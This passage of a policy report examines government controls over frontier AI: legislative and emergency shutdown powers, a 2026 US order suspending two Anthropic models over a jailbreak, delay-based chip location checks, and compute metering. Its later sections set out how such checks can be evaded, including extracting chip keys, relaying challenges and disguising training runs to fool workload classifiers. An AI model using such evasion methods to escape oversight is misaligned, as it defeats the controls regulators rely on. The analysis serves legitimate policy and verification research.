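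Ordinary violations would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency clause up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that earned only the minimum $500 million a year from its system would owe that entire amount after 25 days. The department would have to hold a hearing first, so any fine would come after the emergency, but few companies would risk losing. However, a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it does not count as a violation, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might escape a fine by repairing it afterwards.

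At every stage, the government gives orders and the company's staff carry them out. The department has no account on the company's servers and no key that would let it control them. The bill therefore gives the government power through legal orders, though these can apply to individual users as well as whole systems.

### British and European shutdown powers

A proposal in the House of Commons went further than the American bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and eleven co-sponsors from the Labour and Conservative parties, Plaid Cymru and the independents sought to add a clause to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would have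 needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

Closing a data centre affects far more than stopping a model does, because the same building may hold the records of banks and hospitals that have nothing to do with the emergency. A cloud company can usually switch off one customer's machines instead. The amendment allowed either measure and did not require the minister to try the narrower one first. It required a report to Parliament within seven days of an order.

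The regulations would also have had to set rules on the equipment data centres needed in order to comply, secure channels for the minister to use, and regular drills. Breaking these rules would have been a crime. If the minister, or someone the minister had appointed, reasonably believed that such a crime was happening or about to happen, the regulations could have let them close the premises or "turn off systems". The data centre could then have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

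The amendment's wording would cover an official who enters a building and unplugs the machines. That power is direct, but it does not depend on a secret that a thief in another country could copy. The wording would also cover an official with a remote login, and the amendment left that choice to the regulations. Of the legal texts considered here, the amendment comes closest to allowing exceptional access.

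The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. Members of the House of Lords revived the idea in September, calling for emergency powers that they described as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report.

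That objection is good where the model runs abroad, because an attack on British systems could continue from a foreign data centre. It is less convincing where the model runs in Britain, because switching the model off would stop the attack, at least until someone started another copy.

In October the government proposed an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details left to secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ordering an inspection would let the government read a company's systems, but only with the company's cooperation.

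The European Union already has a form of shutdown power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can offer commitments to reduce the risk instead. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to impose these fines from August 2026.

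The word "recall" comes from product safety law and fits physical products better than AI models. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but gives no separate definition for models. The provider of a hosted model can stop serving European customers, while a provider of open weights can only stop offering new copies. Article 93 gives the Commission no technical access to any model, and the Act does not require providers to build such access for it.

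### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The clearest example of a government stopping a model happened without a shutdown law. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on the company's own staff. By midnight the company had disabled both models worldwide, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

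Anthropic stopped serving Americans too because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch". A tool for suspending individual accounts would not have helped, since the company did not know which accounts to suspend.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had found only a few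 minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The legal basis was also disputed. The letter demanded a licence for any export of the models and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". But a customer who uses a hosted model never receives the weights, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access. Rozenshtein noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised similar doubts. No court had time to rule on the question before the government changed its mind.

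Four House members, including Lieu, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had followed the required process, and who could decide to restore access. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks after signing the letter. The bill addresses some of the letter's questions by naming the officials involved and setting out grounds for an order and a route of appeal. It probably would not have authorised an order like the one in June, because a jailbreak that has caused no harm does not seem to be a covered incident.

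On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. It withdrew the controls four days later, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra filters against cybersecurity tasks. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the restrictions.

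For customers, the effect was much like that of a built-in switch. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies using either model in their products could lose service even if all their staff were American. The harm was limited because Anthropic's older models stayed online. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

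But the government had no way to stop the models itself, and had not required anyone to build one. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares the directive with the export controls that the United States once placed on strong encryption. The comparison is apt because the export controls, unlike the key escrow that the government used alongside them in the 1990s, gave it no technical route to anyone's data.

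### Why a stolen credential matters only for technical power

Suppose a thief breaks into the Secretary of Homeland Security's email account and sends a developer a shutdown order. The order has no effect until someone at the company acts on it, and staff can first call the department to check that it is real. Breaking into the account does not give the thief the Secretary's power, which comes from a statute and the courts that enforce it, so the thief cannot fine the company for the delay.

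Now suppose the department holds a signing key, and the developer's servers stop whenever they receive a command signed with it. A thief who copies the key can stop the model within seconds without anyone's cooperation, because the servers cannot distinguish the thief's command from the Secretary's. The key is the concentrated target that critics of key escrow warned about. Such a target exists only when a credential works without a person having to carry out the command.

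Attackers still have reason to steal the developer's own shutdown accounts. But those accounts exist because someone has to run the servers, and a law that lets a government order a shutdown does not put copies of them anywhere else.

Power exercised by legal order can still be just as extensive. The June directive removed two models worldwide in less than seven hours, despite its doubtful legal basis. A company that refuses an order risks prosecution at once, while a ruling that the order was unlawful may take months. Legal orders protect mainly against thieves and hidden use, and much less against a government that acts openly and makes a mistake.

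### How a mandated switch could make compulsion worse

Critics could reasonably reply that the distinction is less clear than it looks, because a law requiring a tested switch changes what legal orders can achieve. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that did not exist, which gave Apple time and an argument against complying. A company that has already built and rehearsed its switch has neither, so the government can demand a shutdown within minutes. It can also ask for much finer control, such as cutting off one customer or one kind of use.

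Other governments could also send orders to a developer that has staff and customers in their countries, and the developer could not easily claim that it was unable to comply. *Keys Under Doormats* makes this point about access to messages, and it applies equally to a tool for suspending named users.

A forged order might also work better than the example above suggests. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police officers and sent fake emergency requests. Both companies had staff who were supposed to check such requests, but a forgery is more likely to succeed when the request seems urgent. An employee who knows that the fine is $20 million a day, and that an appeal does not pause the order, may prefer to shut the model down before checking the order. The AI Kill Switch Act does not say how a company should confirm that an order is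 genuine.

An outage caused by a forged order would probably last only hours, because the company would have to confirm its compliance to the Secretary, who would know nothing about the order. It could still be very damaging if many essential services used the model, or if the forger timed it to help with another attack.

A compromised staff account is a more serious danger than a forged order, because an intruder who has one doesn't need to forge anything. As with SB 1047, the duty might lead a company to put every shutdown function into one tool. Drills could help by exposing weak checks and making staff faster. Rules could also require a second person's approval and a call to a known number before anyone acts on an order. These checks would take minutes, which matters little if the emergency has developed over days but could matter a great deal in a fast cyberattack.

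A mandated switch does make government power quicker and more precise, but that doesn't make the power technical, because someone at the company still has to act. If the government has no other way to carry out an unlawful order, the company can refuse it, as Apple did, even if the switch makes refusing harder.

### Rules that would give the government a technical route

The American bill and the Commons amendment both leave much of how their shutdown switches would work to later rules. Small differences in those rules could turn a legal power to order a shutdown into a direct technical power to carry one out. None of the rules discussed below exists yet.

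| Possible rule | What the government could do by itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A secure telephone line to named staff | Nothing | Power by legal order |
| A list of users to suspend, which staff review | Nothing | Power by legal order |
| A list that suspends users automatically | Cut off anyone it names | Direct technical power |
| A signed command that servers obey | Stop the model | Direct technical power |
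| A regular authorisation, without which the model stops | Stop the model by withholding it | Direct technical power, as with a chip licence |
| Telemetry showing which servers are running | See whether a shutdown has worked | Read-only mechanism |
| Telemetry that includes users' messages | Read protected data | Exceptional access in the original sense |

A remote trigger would be hard to fit into the American bill as written. The bill requires the company to maintain the ability to act but has no provision for giving that ability to the department, so a company could go to court to challenge a rule requiring a remote trigger. The Commons amendment was more open, since its "secure communication channels" could have meant either a telephone line or a connection that carried commands straight to the machines.

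Telemetry is the more likely problem in the United States, because the bill names it as a way to verify compliance. The department needs little more than a count of active servers to check that a model has stopped, and only after it has issued an order. A permanent feed would exceed that need, especially if officials used it to find the "use patterns" that the bill lets the Secretary identify. Finding those patterns might require records of what people had asked the model, and the department's login to the feed would then be a standing credential that attackers would have reason to steal just to get those records.

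A very short deadline could have the same effect as a remote trigger. If a rule gave a company one minute to obey an order, no employee could check it and consider its consequences in time. The company would have to let its computers act on any message that appeared genuine, and anyone who could produce such a message would control the model.

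## Reporting where a chip is

A location check shows an outsider roughly where a chip is, but in its basic form it can't stop the chip. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get them there. One estimate is that they smuggled in more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. All such estimates are uncertain because researchers have to guess how many shipments went undetected. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and smugglers can divert it at each sale.

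### How a delay-based check works

The most widely discussed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It needs a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known position) and a private key inside the chip, like the one used for attestation. A check has four steps.

1. The server generates a random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and records the time.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the signature.
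3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. From the round-trip time, the server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Because the signal has to go out and back,

distance ≤ 300 km per ms × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2.

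The signing time is the shortest time the chip could take to produce a signature. If nobody knows it, the server can safely use zero, which only loosens the limit.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. With the signing time set to zero, the limit is

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

The reply rules out Hainan, the island in the far south of China, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. It also rules out Hong Kong, at about 2,600 kilometres, and Beijing, at about 4,500. The chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so a signal that went by cable must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. But a smuggler might use radio links for part of the route, which are nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, so a cautious regulator would keep the larger figure.

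The signature prevents another computer in Singapore from answering for the chip. The challenge has to be random because otherwise a chip in Shenzhen could sign answers in advance and leave them with a computer in Singapore to send on time. The smuggler could instead forward each challenge from Singapore to Shenzhen and send the answer back, but the round trip would add at least 17 milliseconds.

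Congested networks, indirect cable routes and slow signing can all make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. If the chip in Singapore took 30 milliseconds to reply, the limit would grow to 4,500 kilometres, far enough to include Hong Kong and Shanghai. A slow reply is therefore not evidence of smuggling. The server can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply. Using several servers narrows the area further, because the chip must be within every server's limit.

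*The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Showing that a chip is within that distance of a server requires a reply in about half a millisecond by the formula, not counting the signing time, so the server would have to be close to the data centre. Telling Singapore from China takes much less precision. Telling Hanoi from China is harder because Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, and a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to show that a chip was not in China.

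### What a fast reply does not prove

The check locates the chip but not the person using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, and every check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. Separate export controls on remote access would have to deal with this. A former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, said that the US defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for such access.

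A reply also shows the chip's location only at the moment of the check. Frequent checks reduce this problem, since moving racks of servers to another country takes days. But a smuggler can disconnect the chips before moving them and never reconnect them. The server can't distinguish a smuggled chip from one that has failed, is under repair or belongs to a data centre with no internet connection. A missing reply can give investigators a lead, but someone then has to visit the site or ask the owner to explain.

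### What leaks and what a stolen key permits

Each check reveals the chip's identity, its rough location and whether it is online. This does not expose users' data, but the records of many chips over several months could show how large a company's data centres are, when it opens a new one and when it has an outage. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would value such records, and could collect them directly if chips answered challenges from anyone. A careful design would therefore let only approved servers send challenges. A thief who stole one server's credentials could then locate the chips that accept its challenges, but could not use those credentials to read the chips' data or stop them from working.

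A chip's owner is the person most likely to steal its private key. A smuggler who extracts the key can put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will answer every challenge on time while the chip runs in China. If each chip has its own key, the smuggler must repeat the extraction for every chip. A list of device keys stolen from the manufacturer would be far more useful, because it would let smugglers hide whole shipments.

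A stolen device key can also cause harm unrelated to smuggling. NVIDIA's cloud customers already rely on attestation to check the chips they rent. If location checks used the same key, smugglers trying to defeat those checks would have a new reason to extract it. The key would not decrypt anything by itself, but a thief could use it to impersonate a secure chip, and a customer might then send confidential data to the thief's machine. A separate key for location checks would reduce this risk.

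### Tests, accuracy and cost

Researchers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, which suggests that regulators could rent some of them instead of building them all. The demonstration is good evidence that existing chips can answer signed challenges without new hardware. It provides much less evidence about whether the check would work against an owner trying to extract the key.

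The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, reviewed the options in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It found delay-based methods the most promising and thought that a version using only software was feasible and fairly cheap. Transformer reports IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. The system would also need between 100 and 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each a year:

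100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

These sums are small compared with the value of the chips. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that the chips smuggled to China in 2024 were worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

CSET published the most detailed assessment in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning (GPS), estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and delay-based checks, which CSET calls "ping-based". They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. GPS signals, for example, are easy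 to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two acceptable methods. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This result is strong within the model because it held across so many combinations of assumptions. But nobody has run either method on a large share of the world's chips, so the researchers had to assume how often smugglers would defeat each one. Feldgoise told Tavenner that delay-based checks had serious limitations and that nobody could know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET recommended combining these checks with a small number of inspections.

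### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 15 May. Its seven co-sponsors included Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, explains that the bill would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

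The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That figure leaves out what chip companies would spend on the checks.

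On 28 June Huizenga proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add the measure to the annual defence bill. The requirements had loosened over time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first two versions, and the table adds the June amendment.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
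| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Due in 180 days | Due in one year | Optional part of a rule due in one year |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Due in two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The June text would require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. Commerce could choose from the following:

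- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- delay-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted a chip

The statements that the bill calls "attestations" come from a company, not a chip, so Commerce could carry out the law without adding anything to a chip. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a trusted cloud company might only have to sign statements, while a small reseller's customers might have to accept delay-based checks.

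The amendment's mandate covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres and does not apply to chips in the United States. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a location check that involves physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American companies' competitiveness and met certain other conditions.

Rehman, who supports location checks, points out that "periodic" audits may be announced in advance. An operator who knows the inspection date can move incriminating equipment beforehand, or perhaps borrow chips to fill empty racks.

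### The clause on unauthorised use

The June amendment would also require Commerce to study stronger mechanisms, with reports due after two years and then annually for three more. The study would have to cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method that Commerce considers appropriate for "the prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. Preventing use goes well beyond reporting a location. Both operating licences and geofencing, which makes a device work only within a permitted area, would fit the description.

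The CAIS Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June wording is weaker. Under it, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Read literally, this would not prohibit Commerce from requiring a kill switch. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law.

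A chip company that challenged a kill-switch rule in court would still have good arguments. The wording shows that Congress did not have kill switches in mind, and most of the bill concerns verification. The study must estimate whether each method would slow chips down or create new vulnerabilities, and what it would cost to defeat the method on a large scale. Commerce must also prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger requirements. But the bill would leave the most controversial mechanisms to a later rule, and Congress could easily have written a clear prohibition.

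The first study, due 210 days after the bill became law, must identify mechanisms for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip. The word "accessed" is also broad. It could include illegal use over the internet, which a location check cannot detect. Detecting it would probably require records of who was using the chip, and perhaps of what they were doing with it, which would be far more intrusive than reporting a rough position.

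### The defence bill of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the final text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the bill has new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it within days. Negotiators may have changed the June wording, including the clause on kill switches.

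The chip measures gained support after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in early December about the possible diversion of chips to China. A year earlier, NVIDIA had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a different chip export measure from the annual defence bill.

### NVIDIA and the trade associations

NVIDIA has not endorsed the Chip Security Act, and it published its statement against kill switches soon after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips. Transformer argues that the company treats kill switches and tracking as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its products. A customer who suspects that an American chip reports to the American government may not care whether it reports only its location.

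The CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that location checks are "technically feasible to develop". According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that NVIDIA had also privately told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically achievable.

NVIDIA has built its own location software. Reuters reported in December 2025 that customers could choose to install the program, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The program fits the company's exception for optional features under the user's control, and it weakens any claim that a delay-based check must create a backdoor. But a smuggler would not install an optional program, and a mandatory one would remove the choice that makes NVIDIA's version acceptable to the company.

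In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome". They said the government should complete a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. They also said many data centres have no connection to outside networks, and engineers would have to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before it could become mandatory.

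The CAIS Action Fund replied that this last demand was circular, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. That criticism is fair, but the groups' objection to the original 180-day deadline was also reasonable. Working prototypes do not show that a system can be ready in that time to handle hundreds of thousands of chips, with their repairs, resales and network failures. Later versions of the bill addressed much of this complaint by allowing a year. The June version also requires a study before the rules and gives operators reasonable time to fix a failed check. A data centre without outside connections could use audits.

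The commercial objection is harder to assess. Some critics fear that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips are still less capable. Supporters answer that the United States could safely sell to more countries if it could detect smuggling, and the June text tells Commerce to consider recommending looser controls for chips with a mechanism. Which effect would be larger depends mostly on whether Commerce loosened the controls, and customers who could already buy freely would gain nothing from the check.

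### The supporters' comparison with Clipper

Support for tracking extends beyond AI safety groups. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the bill "a measured approach". The CAIS Action Fund responds most directly to the comparison with Clipper. It argues that a delay-based check needs no new hardware, cannot read what a chip is computing, and would be run transparently by companies, whereas Clipper relied on a secret algorithm and government access to keys.

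The point about data is the strongest. A location key signs challenges and cannot decrypt messages, so the main objection to key escrow does not apply. The software also does not need to monitor or interrupt the chip's work. It is less reassuring that a company could install the check as an update, because a later update could add functions to it. However, vendors already have that power over their chips.

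The CAIS Action Fund is only partly right that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text would allow Commerce to verify a chip's location in any way it considered appropriate. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. This would create a government database of the world's most powerful AI chips, and a single break-in could reveal much of what Commerce knew about them. The database would not be spyware in the usual sense, because the law would be public and the record would not include what the chips computed.

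Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. That benefit has to be weighed against the risk of theft, which inspectors could reduce by keeping exact addresses offline and storing only the country in the main database.

### A check that reports and a check that blocks

The answers to the five questions differ between a check that only reports a chip's location and one that also stops the chip when the check fails. The table includes an on-site audit for comparison.

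| Question | On-site audit | Check that only reports | Check that blocks the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider read or control the system? | Read-only | Read-only | Control |
| Does it work without the operator acting? | No, the operator has to admit the inspector | Yes, if the chip answers automatically | Yes |
| Is there a standing credential? | No | The chip's key and the server's credentials | The same, and often a key that signs permission to run |
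| How many systems does one credential reach? | None | One for a chip's key, possibly thousands for a server's credentials | Possibly every chip that relies on the server |
| Can the operator see, refuse or remove it? | Yes, but refusal may bring penalties | Usually, but refusal may bring penalties | The operator can see it, but refusing it stops the chip |

A reporting check gives the outsider a little direct technical power, because the server can learn a chip's rough location without the operator's help. It does not expose protected content and cannot change how the chip runs, so it is not exceptional access in either sense. CNAS (2025) recommended software that could leave the owner with more control, by letting them prove that a chip is not in China. If the owner starts each check and decides who sees the result, an outsider learns nothing without the owner's cooperation, although a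 law can still penalise an owner who doesn't provide proof.

A false result from a reporting check can lead to an innocent company being investigated or losing its export licence. But an official can ask for an explanation or send an inspector before anyone restricts the chips. A blocking check stops the chip before anyone investigates, so an attacker can stop a chip by triggering a false result.

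Suppose that a chip in Singapore normally replies in 4 milliseconds, which limits its distance to 600 kilometres. Its firmware allows it to run only if the server can place it within 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Hainan. An attacker floods the data centre's internet connection and adds 10 milliseconds to every reply:

300 × (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 2,100 km.

The chip has not moved, but it fails the check and stops, along with every other chip on the same connection. Taking the landmark server offline would also stop all the chips that relied on it, unless they could use another server.

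Two separate rules could produce this result without a blocking check in the chip. Commerce could require an ordinary reporting check, and another rule could require an operating licence. If the computer that issued the licences automatically refused any chip that had failed its location check, the two mechanisms together would work as a geofence. This is why the test follows a reading to its last automatic consequence. The location software would still only report a position, and one could truthfully describe that software alone as containing no kill switch.

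## Measuring how much computation a chip performs

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore but not what it is computing. Many rules on powerful AI depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. A US executive order of October 2023, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25. Both relied on developers' own figures. In April 2026 Ansari found that none of the United States, the EU and Britain had an independent technical way to check such figures.

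Metering could provide that check. The possible records range from a cloud company's bills to copies of the model itself, and they reveal very different amounts of information.

| Record | Contents | Storage | Who can read it, and when | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Customer, type and number of chips, hours of use | The cloud company's accounts | The cloud company at any time, officials on request or in regular reports | Usable now |
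| Operation counter | Total operations performed | The chip | The owner at any time, a regulator when the chip sends a signed total | Needs research and development |
| Workload log | Whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing other work | The chip or the cloud company's monitoring system | The cloud company at any time, a regulator when it receives a signed summary | Usable now if the operator cooperates, soon if not |
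| Weight snapshots | Copies of the model during training, or hashes of them | Copies with the operator, hashes on a server that inspectors trust | Inspectors, when they check a declared training run | Needs research and development |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone who has the file can recompute its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

### How a regulator could notice a large training run

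Suppose a company rents 25,000 chips to train a model. Each chip could in theory perform 10^15 operations a second, but it actually performs 4 × 10^14 because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Over that time the company pays for about 69 million chip-hours. The bill does not show how efficiently the chips worked, but a regulator can do without that figure. Even at full theoretical speed, reaching the threshold takes

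10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours.

A customer with 1,000 of these chips would need more than three years to use 28 million chip-hours. The regulator could therefore ask cloud companies to name only the customers who pass that mark. The company in the example would pass it after 46 days, with most of its training still to come. Monthly totals would be precise enough. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

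An official can use the total to decide whom to ask, and it consists of little more than a name, a type of chip and a number. It does not prove that the company is training a model, because the company might be answering requests from millions of users or simulating the climate.

A customer could try to avoid notice by renting 5,000 chips from each of five cloud companies. Each company would sell about 14 million chip-hours, half the threshold. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Catching it requires adding the five totals together, so the companies must know who really owns each customer. Second-by-second readings from the chips would not help unless someone also combined them.

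Chips in a developer's own data centre generate no cloud bill, but they do use electricity. If each chip in the example drew 700 watts, the chips alone would use 420,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a much smaller language model. An electricity meter would easily register the larger run, but its readings alone could not distinguish that run from other heavy computing.

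### Counters inside the chip

NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and people read them through the chip's firmware, so an owner who could alter the firmware might falsify the total. A trustworthy meter would need a counter that the owner could not reset and a private key to sign the count. At the end of the example run, each chip would report 4 × 10^21 operations, and the regulator would add up 25,000 such reports.

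Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest but would offer the least protection against a dishonest owner. Petrie's embedded security blocks could count operations across the chip, but Ansari doubts that they are large enough to hold defences against attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage. A guarantee processor would be easier to defend, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

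Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. The review cites an estimate that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after chipmakers had developed such meters.

The counter would be easiest to trust on a cloud company's chips, but it would add least there because the company's bills already give a good estimate of a customer's total computation. It would be most useful on chips that a developer owns, but the developer also has the best opportunity to tamper with those. A counter alone cannot stop a chip, though it could become part of a control mechanism if an operating licence allowed a fixed amount of computation and the counter deducted from it.

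### Telling training from other work

To train a model, a chip runs data forward through it and then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, and leaves traces in the chip's power use, temperature and memory traffic. A program called a classifier can learn to recognise these traces.

Ansari reported that classifiers had reached 95 per cent accuracy on ordinary work, but nobody had systematically tested them against people trying to disguise training. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine standard measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. In the test without disguised training,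 it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other runs, so a regulator who checked 1,000 innocent customers might accuse about 31.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with other jobs or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. Accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent, even when they included disguises designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the hardest cases. Detection was nearly perfect when several chips worked together, which is encouraging because large training runs need thousands. However, the experiments used at most eight chips.

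The results apply best to a cloud company monitoring its customers, who cannot alter the measurements. A chip owner hiding work from a regulator might falsify them, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need tamper-resistant hardware.

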